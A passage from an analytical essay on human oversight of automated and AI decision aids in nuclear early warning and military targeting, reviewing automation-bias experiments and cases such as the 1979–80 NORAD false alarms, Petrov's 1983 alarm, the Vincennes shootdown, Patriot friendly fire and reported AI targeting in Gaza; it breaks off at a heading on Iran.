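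Their model also gives a reason for hope, because the human share rises when the person weighs the two kinds of mistake differently from the machine's designers. In one case, where the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, the human share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% once the two thresholds differed more than tenfold. A president who feared a mistaken war far more than the engineers had assumed would keep real influence, even without better information about the attack.

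Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that governments should decide in advance how many misses and false alarms they can accept, and build that choice into the system. Operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is drifting. He thinks a last-minute override is a weak safeguard when the person making it is under pressure and has no more information than the system. If a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he doubts that one stressed operator would do better.

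This argument is persuasive for the case he discusses, in which soldiers have to judge whether a white van carries a bomb. Armed forces encounter many vans and can learn from their mistakes. The argument is less persuasive for nuclear warning, where designers have no such experience and would have to set *p* years ahead, without knowing what crisis the system would face. A leader's estimate may also be poor, but the leader can consider what the other government said that morning.

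### Noise, bias and missing facts

How much a person can help also depends on what is wrong with the information. A random error, such as a burst of interference, has no consistent direction and seldom appears on two separate sensors at once, so comparing sources and waiting both help. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the most likely value for the average time officers take to clear up an alarm from one kind of sensor is 3.5 minutes. For a land-based missile attack, the model's most likely figure for an American president's decision time is about 20 minutes, if the president is prepared to launch after a single kind of warning. Only about 0.3% of such false alarms would remain unresolved after that time. With the model's 3.25 minutes for a submarine attack, about 40% would remain unresolved.

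Systematic bias skews every report in the same direction. For instance, software might classify any dispersal of mobile missiles as preparation for an attack, even though a frightened government would also disperse them for protection. A leader who waits will get more reports with the same bias, and counting them as separate evidence will make the leader more certain without being better informed. People can learn to correct for a known bias, but they need a record of how often the system has been wrong in similar situations, and nuclear crises are too rare to provide one.

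An omission may be the hardest fault to notice, because everything on the screen can be true. A summary might correctly report that missile crews are leaving their bases but omit a message, sent the day before, announcing an exercise. A leader who had seen that message would have considered the movements routine. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who checked facts against excerpts worked faster than those with the full text but missed more key information. Shorter summaries are one of the main attractions of a decision aid, and for each one a person or program must judge in advance what the leader will not need.

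A person can question a doubtful claim on the screen, but to find a missing one they have to ask for information they haven't been shown. An adviser who had read the original messages could do that. So could one who had spoken to the other government, if the conference gave them time to speak.

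## Do people follow bad advice from a machine?

A person checking a machine can make what psychologists call an error of commission, by following a wrong prompt, or an error of omission, by missing a problem because the machine gave no prompt. Both can come from automation bias. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject output they should have followed. An officer with automation bias might confirm a false alarm, while one with algorithm aversion might dismiss a warning of a real attack or overrule software that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

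### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited experiment on both kinds of error in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments could not.

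Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of those events. The aid also gave six false prompts, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these prompts 65% of the time, and only one student resisted all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 84% for those without it. Every event in the cockpit task counted the same, but in nuclear warning a single false prompt could matter more than any number of correct responses. An aid could therefore raise an officer's average accuracy and still make a disaster more likely.

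The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is a problem for the idea that responsibility makes the human in the loop careful, since working with a machine may weaken the feeling of responsibility.

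A second study, with 144 students, tested some remedies. Pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. Ordering students to verify every prompt did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand obeyed fewer false prompts, an average of 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, seemingly because they doubted the prompts more. But they missed just as many events that the machine failed to announce.

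Professional pilots can also follow bad advice from a machine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs that could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So how people, including officers and presidents, say they would respond to a machine's warning is weak evidence of what they will do.

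### Friend or enemy aircraft

More recent experiments use AI and a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

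People's willingness to switch after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts come closest to the right balance.

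The pattern is plausible, but the experiment does not quite show over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice had corrected a mistake or caused one. Participants also got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) analysed responses to good and bad advice separately in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

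These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed its advice, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public.

According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion the much bigger problem. But the true rate of aversion could be far lower, because the researchers counted any failure to switch as a rejection. They acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they trusted themselves, not because they distrusted the AI. Judging by the number of trials, the count also seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from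 the start. If so, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

Counting only switched answers also misses some automation bias. When the AI endorsed a participant's wrong answer, there was no switch to count, so the experiment recorded no error. Such agreement could be dangerous in a crisis because it may stop a person from checking further.

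Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that training helped the cadets do better than the public. Cadets knew more about AI and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. But after controlling for group, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, although the cadets averaged 77% and the public 52%. Military training or selection might explain the difference, but so might timing, since the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. The researchers correctly argue that the task had not changed, but people's expectations of AI may have.

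Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when they believed that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they believed it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets were responding to a label, since the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong just as often. Their behavior therefore only resembled calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. An officer could make the same mistake with a system that passed all its peacetime tests and was then used in a crisis unlike any of them.

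Whether the adviser was a machine also made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, and the gap for the matched public was only slightly larger. In the full nine-country survey, a well-tested human persuaded more people than a well-tested AI. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser. That deference can do more damage when the adviser is software, because a fault in a program can mislead every command centre that runs it, while a tired analyst misleads one shift.

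### A false warning of nuclear attack

Identifying an aircraft is a job for junior personnel, and nobody in these surveys had to decide whether to start a war. Tao Burga ran the experiment closest to that decision as an undergraduate. It was for his honours thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile by IAPS, the policy institute where he became a fellow. He summarises the results in *AI-nuclear integration*.

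Burga asked 113 people to imagine five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. The indicators ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, which Burga had written himself but presented as an analysis of the same indicators by a language model trained on military data.

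After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw the AI assess all four correctly. Another saw it fail once, when it reported a very high risk in a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly quiet, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

Of the people whose AI aid had always been right, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an aid. This suggests that the advice persuaded roughly another 23 in every 100 to launch. The people with an aid could read all the evidence that the AI supposedly had. Its record of four correct calls was also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that was right only two-thirds of the time would get four crises in a row right about one time in five.

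The group that had seen the AI fail launched in 9.1% of cases, about the same as the group with no aid. Burga concludes that showing operators a serious failure in training may protect them from automation bias. This is the most hopeful finding in the experiment, but it doesn't show whether these people had become better at telling the AI's true warnings from false ones or just less willing to act on any warning. The test contained a false warning and no comparable true one, so someone who ignored the AI would have done perfectly. The failure they had seen was also of the same kind as the one in the test, so it might not have prepared them for an AI that wrongly reported that all was well.

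The groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable aid, 3 among 34 without one and 4 among 44 who had seen the failure. Because the 31.4% launch rate comes from only 35 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 48%. Most participants had no relevant expertise, though 9% had some connection with the armed forces and 7% reported significant knowledge of nuclear security.

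Burga also points out that no group received the same warning from a human expert. An analyst who had called four crises correctly might have persuaded just as many people to launch, and the aircraft experiments give some reason to think so. In that case, the result would still matter for a president with an AI adviser, but it would be evidence about trusted advisers in general.

Participants could only choose whether to launch, so the experiment could not test whether a false warning that persuades few people to launch would persuade many more to raise the alert level. Burga notes that raising the alert level, though a smaller step, could also contribute to an escalation spiral.

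Real leaders might resist the AI's advice better than these participants did, because so much depends on the decision and they may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Burga gives equally good reasons to expect them to do worse. They would be under more stress, could not read thousands of indicators themselves, and might have had years of good experience with the system.

### Experts who questioned the machine, and groups who used it to agree

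People in a discussion can behave quite differently from people answering a survey alone. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) convened experts on technology and the region to work through a scenario in which China blockaded Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and predict the consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room.

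Participants in the exercise took time to trust the AI, as they would with any other adviser. That delay may help crisis stability, although Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that it could also leave the United States one step behind its opponent. They do not assume that real officials would be so careful. One expert compared having the AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict either. The exercise shows that informed people think of the right questions when invited to discuss an AI adviser. It does not show whether they would ask those questions with missiles reportedly in flight, or whether they would get useful answers.

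A simulation by the European Leadership Network, a group of former and future officials and other specialists, is less reassuring. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups went through the same nuclear crisis three times. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second round added deepfakes, cyber disruption and false information made with AI. The third kept these and added warnings about points where bias might enter the decision.

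Group members treated an AI assessment as confirmation when it matched what they already believed, and tended to set it aside when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. The same people thus showed both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Few groups could identify a point at which users would question the system's assumptions or ask how they would recognise an error in it.

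This selective trust is a problem even if the AI is unbiased. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the other side is preparing to attack, and consults an AI that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the AI agrees, the leader's estimate should rise to 86%, and if it disagrees, the estimate should fall to 27%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average 60%, the same as the starting estimate. A leader who accepts agreement but ignores disagreement goes up to 86% or stays at 60%, which averages 74%. Consulting the AI therefore makes this leader more suspicious on average, whether or not the other side is preparing to attack.

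Selective trust would also make a sceptical leader more sceptical, so its effect depends on what the leader already believed. Many workshop participants assumed before the simulation began that any conciliatory signal would be a trick. Pogrebna and Paul also report a concern about the opposite error, that leaders could make bolder moves if a low estimate of the risk of war looked precise.

The workshop report gives no counts of who did what, and much of it is participants' opinions about how real leaders would behave. Every group also completed the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any change between rounds. The report is better evidence that selective trust can happen than of how common it is.

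### When the machine writes the list of options

A decision aid can influence a leader without recommending anything, by supplying the options and the numbers attached to them. No experiment here tests that with an AI system, but *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tests how much the list of options matters. In its survey, 2,957 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half were told 2 million. Everyone later chose again with both strikes on the list.

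Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0% when the smaller strike was added. That is not irrational in itself, because a person can accept one strike and reject another that kills twenty times as many people. The other half saw the smaller strike first, and their total support for nuclear use barely changed when the larger one was added, from 31.6% to 32.2%. It is more troubling that support was about eight percentage points higher among those who had considered the larger strike first, even though both halves now had the same three options. Some of them seem to have seen the smaller strike as a moderate compromise, and one called it "kind of like a bargain".

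The estimate of American losses mattered even more. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8% when participants saw no figure for troop deaths and 50% when they saw a projection of 40,000. An AI system that overestimated the losses from continuing a conventional war could therefore push a leader towards nuclear use even if only people made the recommendation. The participants were members of the public with no training in nuclear policy, whereas a president would have advisers who could question the figures. Those advisers could do this better if they had drawn up their own options before seeing the machine's list.

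### Why the results differ

The experiments that measured responses to wrong advice produced very different rates:

| Experiment | What people had to go on | What they knew of the aid | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Accurate gauges and a map, while also steering | Often right, but they had heard it could fail | 65% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Their own answer, given first | A short description | 18% |
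| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Their own answer, given first | A short description | 8% |
| Burga, reliable aid | 25 indicators, shown with the AI's assessment | Four correct assessments | 31% launched |
| Burga, aid that had failed | 25 indicators, shown with the AI's assessment | Three correct assessments and one bad failure | 9% launched |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because pressing a button on a simulated instrument panel is a much smaller step than ordering a nuclear strike. But differences in the studies' design may help explain why the rates differ. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they received any advice, and they may have wanted to stand by it. The students in the cockpit and the participants in the nuclear crisis had no earlier answer to defend, and neither do most warning officers.

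Workload probably matters too. The students could have checked every prompt against a gauge, but doing so would have taken their attention off the steering, and most prompts were right. In Burga's crises, checking meant reading 25 indicators in less than two minutes, with a ready-made answer beside them.

Users' experience with the aid may be the most important difference. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Similarly, Burga found that one visible failure was enough to remove the effect. This makes it hard to have both a good warning system and a watchful officer, since a better system gives its users fewer reasons to watch it. If an aid fails once in every 1,000 uses, an officer who has used it 200 times has an 82% chance of never having seen it fail.

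### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments followed people for longer than a single session or a few hours of practice. Warning officers use the same systems for months or years, and over that time they could learn a system's weaknesses or become less attentive. The cadets' results provide little evidence about either effect because the cadets had no previous experience with the AI they were judging.

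The evidence also doesn't cover senior leaders. The cadets were under 23 on average and were training to be junior officers. A president is older and more used to doubting advisers, but may have spent far less time with the software than the officers who run it. Chivvis and Kavanagh think prior experience with a system could decide whether it helps or harms, and a leader who first sees its output in a real crisis would have no such experience.

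The evidence on teams is limited. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, but the second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, and neither student had authority over the other. Specialists in a nuclear conference can check different sources, which should help, but their differences in rank may not. In the European workshop, people who spoke confidently tended to have more influence. If such a person repeated the AI's assessment, others might mistake it for an independent opinion.

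The volunteers in these studies had nothing serious to lose, and a laboratory could not ethically make people believe that a city was about to be destroyed. Only real alarms can show how people treat a machine's warning when they think it might be true.

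## What happened when people had to judge a machine under pressure?

Governments have released records of several alarms in which officers had to decide whether to believe a computer's report of a nuclear attack. Official inquiries have also examined air defence crews who fired on the wrong aircraft. The important facts in each case are what the system showed, what else the people knew, how long they had to decide and what they did.

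### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre put William Odom on a conference call. Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A radar on the West Coast had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, and Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "a very chilling experience". Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the radar had picked up part of a rocket falling out of orbit.

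Three more alarms serious enough to set aircraft moving followed within eight months. The details come from the senators, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and a report by Defense Secretary Harold Brown attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

| Alarm | What the system showed | What else people could see | How long it took | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One missile, due to land in the sea off Oregon | No second radar confirmed it | A few minutes, until the predicted impact time was passing | Held a threat assessment conference, but did not bring in the defence secretary |
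| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles on their way | Satellites and radars were working and showed no attack | Under 6 minutes | Sent up fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, at one command post; 220 at another later | No sensor had detected anything | 32 minutes to the formal end, though officers had doubts from the start | Bomber crews started their engines; a Pacific command aircraft took off |
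| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 land-based missiles | No sensor had detected anything | 17 minutes | Bomber crews started their engines again |

The November alarm came from a simulated attack used for testing that got into NORAD's live display. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test software had moved into the live system in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. A 46-cent chip apparently caused the June 1980 alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

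Officers could reject these alarms because the faults lay between the sensors and the screens. Some satellite and radar data reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, without passing through NORAD's computers. In November, officers at both places noticed within a minute that this data did not match the attack on the display. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had two more clues in June: the missile counts did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. One display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

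The October alarm was harder to judge because the radar was tracking a real object but had misclassified it, so comparing the screen with that radar would not have helped. The officers needed other radars and a few minutes to wait, and both were available.

In one early repair, NORAD switched to a backup computer that avoided the faulty part but sent every command post the same information. This may have removed a useful clue, because if the backup had developed its own fault, the command posts might all have shown the same wrong number. The direct sensor feeds would then have mattered even more.

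People acted before they had finished judging. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, and did so on 3 June in less than two minutes. The Pacific command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because convening the conference had already set its launch in motion. Hart and Goldwater defend the order to start engines, since bombers have only minutes to escape and starting an engine does not send anyone to war. Their defence is reasonable, but the duty officer was following a rule that left little room for judgement. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's.

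Brzezinski's experience is less reassuring than the officers'. Robert Gates, who had worked on his staff, described it in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, Odom called again to say other warning systems showed nothing.

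The Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, puts it on 3 June 1980. The later date fits a false display that first appeared at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. If that date is right, the duty officers, who could see the sensor readings, suspected a false alarm from the start, while the man who would have woken the president had only been given a number by telephone and believed the attack was real. The story is second-hand and Gates published it years later, so the details may be wrong, but it suggests that evidence for doubting an alarm can fail to reach senior officials.

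Accounts also differ on how strongly the forces reacted in November. Kimball writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any extra alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown wrote within days or weeks of the event and had access to the records, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

None of these alarms came during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been jumpier if tension with Moscow had been serious or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with an alarm. The second possibility was plausible, because on 15 March 1980 a Soviet training exercise launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one looked threatening enough for officers to hold a threat assessment conference. If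 the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches alongside the false numbers.

### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Stanislav Petrov faced a false alarm at a much more dangerous time and had less to check it against. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "LAUNCH". Within minutes the system had reported five American missiles. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that it rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

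There was no rule about how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the leadership with less time. He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He could not be sure he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for a missile launch.

Petrov's evidence that the alarm was false was fairly weak. Ground radar showed no missiles, and he trusted it more than the satellites. But radar could detect a missile only well after launch, so at first it would have shown nothing in a real attack either. Another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, although he was instructed to go by the computer. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 checks, which struck him as suspiciously perfect. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that he expected the United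 States to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He put his confidence at the time no higher than 50/50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

Petrov expected a real American attack to be a barrage because of his knowledge of strategy, which no sensor could have supplied. That expectation could also have misled him if the United States had planned a small opening strike against Soviet leaders. An AI system with information about what Soviet officers expected of an attack might produce a more convincing false alarm, showing hundreds of missiles in a plausible order.

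Tensions that autumn should have made the alarm easier to believe. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. Since 1981, the KGB's "main objective" had been not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by Yuri Andropov, its chairman at the time (National Security Archive, 2018). By 1983 Andropov led the Soviet Union. Yet Petrov said that he had no time to think about starting a third world war and considered only whether the computer was reliable. This may have kept the political tension from swaying him, because a satellite's reliability does not depend on how hostile the Americans are. Someone judging whether an attack was likely could not have set the politics aside so easily.

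Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is less clear. In the BBC's account, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if he had confirmed the attack. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. Dvorkin's view seems better founded, because several command posts stood between Petrov and the leaders, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after the first warheads had landed. But if Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had one less reason to doubt the alarm.

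American and Soviet officers also had different duties. The Americans were doing their job when they compared sources, but Petrov departed from his instructions. He thought that colleagues with a purely military education would have passed the alarm on. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. He also said that nobody would have criticized him for reporting an attack. Reporting a malfunction exposed him to far more blame if he was wrong.

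### Why near misses are a poor sample

The public knows about these alarms partly by chance. The alarm of 28 May 1980, when a screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, stayed secret for decades. A Soviet general revealed Petrov's alarm only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Other alarms, handled better or worse, may still be classified.

A worse problem is that if an officer had confirmed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few people would be left to study the case. Every famous nuclear false alarm is therefore one that somebody rejected, and this would be true whether officers were very good at rejecting them or just lucky. Smaller failures, such as bombers taking off or a president hearing that an attack was real, could have left a record. The American investigations of 1979 and 1980 found neither, which is evidence that the checks worked.

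The full count of alarms gives a better picture than the memorable ones alone. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. (The 999 conferences mentioned earlier appear to include only the second kind.) Four alarms reached the next level, and none reached the president. This is an impressive record for ordinary false alarms, but the sample of serious ones is tiny. A process that failed half the time would still handle four in a row correctly about one time in sixteen.

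The fame of Petrov's case also gives a misleading idea of how most false alarms end. In the American record, it is much more common for an officer to telephone another command post and find that its screen is blank, which does not require an unusual person. One man defying a computer is better known because it makes a better story.

Past alarms also cannot show whether officers would recognise a real attack, because all of them were false. Someone who automatically rejected every alarm would have been right every time. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of June 1980 could have coped with a genuine attack that began with stray data.

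### The Vincennes and the airliner

The air defence cases are selected in the opposite way, because they are known for crews' fatal mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. People often describe this as a case of automation bias. Kania (2018), for instance, writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that the ship's Aegis system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted Aegis too much to challenge it. Others say almost the reverse, that Aegis was right and the crew overrode it.

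The navy's own inquiry, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports the second version better than the first. Aegis tracked aircraft by radar but could not identify their type, and the data it collected was accurate, according to a review in the report by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The plane was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. But 20 to 30 seconds before that decision, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others on watch also believed this, although Crowe was not sure that they had reached the conclusion independently. "Overrode" is not quite the right word, though, because Rogers relied on what his crew told him rather than rejecting a correct altitude he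 had seen.

The mistaking of the airliner for a fighter also began with a person using the equipment. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. An operator picked up a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had aimed the query at the airport in Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and the query did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The code may have been a genuine reply from another plane that the crew attributed to the airliner.

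Other things the crew knew made the mistake easier to make. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The plane had left 27 minutes behind schedule, was heading towards the ship, and did not answer repeated radio warnings. But it was flying inside a civilian air corridor, and one officer suggested that it might be an airliner. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat.

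According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty thought that stress, "task fixation" and a distorted reading of the data might have contributed to the crew's mistake. The crew expected an attack, and some of them seem to have read accurate numbers as confirmation of one. Crowe recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

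Crowe also argued that the errors probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, the plane would still have been an unidentified contact presumed hostile, and the false altitude was only one fact among many. His judgement deserves some caution, because his first public account had the plane diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor, and the inquiry contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But if he was right, the case is more worrying for crisis stability, because even accurate information from the machine would not have saved the airliner. Given what the crew expected by then, they would have needed stronger evidence that the plane was harmless than anyone could produce in five minutes.

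### Patriot crews in Iraq

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter and killed three aircrew, according to Fox News. Patriot is a highly automated system that detects, classifies and intercepts incoming missiles and aircraft. The system misclassified the friendly aircraft as threats, and the crews did not stop it.

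The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also found that the identification systems performed poorly and that the batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. The operators therefore had little independent evidence they could use to correct the machine. They also had little time, because a short-range ballistic missile lands within minutes of launch.

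Training made this worse, because an operator who expects missiles and sees a symbol for one has no obvious reason to check further. For 12 years, the army had taught Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

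The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. That rate is consistent with eleven targets, made up of the two friendly aircraft and the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots appear to have intercepted. One more shootdown would have raised it to 25%, so it is a poor guide to how often such errors would happen in a longer war. A third shootdown came close to happening when another Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

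The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate sensor data because they expected an attack. Crews in the Patriot batteries failed to correct a wrong classification by their system. Telling crews to trust their equipment more might have helped on the ship but done harm in the batteries, and telling them to trust it less might have done the reverse. Both groups lacked a quick way to find out which part of their picture of the situation was wrong.

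The problem has continued beyond the early versions of both systems. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American jets over the Red Sea in 2024, its crew did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. People cannot know how far to trust a system if nobody has told them that part of it has failed.

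### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Time was short in all these cases because something was, or seemed to be, flying towards somebody. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls this an inherent shortage of time and contrasts it with an induced shortage, which commanders create by making people keep up with a machine. The paper's main example of an induced shortage is Israel's use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

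Most of what is publicly known about Israel's targeting systems comes from anonymous Israeli sources who spoke to two news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The sources described the Gospel, which proposed targets, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. One said automation had increased output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Officers then had to approve or reject each one. One source said officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked, enough to check that the target was a man. Another compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

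The Israeli army disputed this account in 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because an army can require an independent examination while some of its officers, under pressure, complete it in 20 seconds. Logs of how long each approval took and how often reviewers rejected a target could show what happened in practice, but outsiders do not have them.

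If the sources are right, human reviewers were checking for the wrong error. The sources said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes because it had marked someone with little or no connection to a militant group. Checking that the target was male would catch some mistaken identities, but it could not reveal that a man on the list was a civilian. A reviewer would have needed to examine the evidence Lavender used to mark him, and perhaps evidence it had not used.

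The army could have avoided this shortage by adding reviewers or approving fewer targets. Spending 20 minutes on each of 100 targets a day would take about 33 hours, or just over four analysts working eight-hour shifts. This is only an illustration, because the figure of 100 a day came from a description of automated targeting in general, while the 20-second figure was for Lavender. Some targets move, and delay can let a dangerous person escape or put soldiers at risk. That could justify rushing some decisions, but not every decision on the list.

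Amoroso and colleagues also point out that officers have an incentive to follow the machine, because an officer who wrongly overrules it will take the blame, while one who follows it can blame the machine. Petrov was in a similar position 40 years earlier.

### Iran and the Minab school

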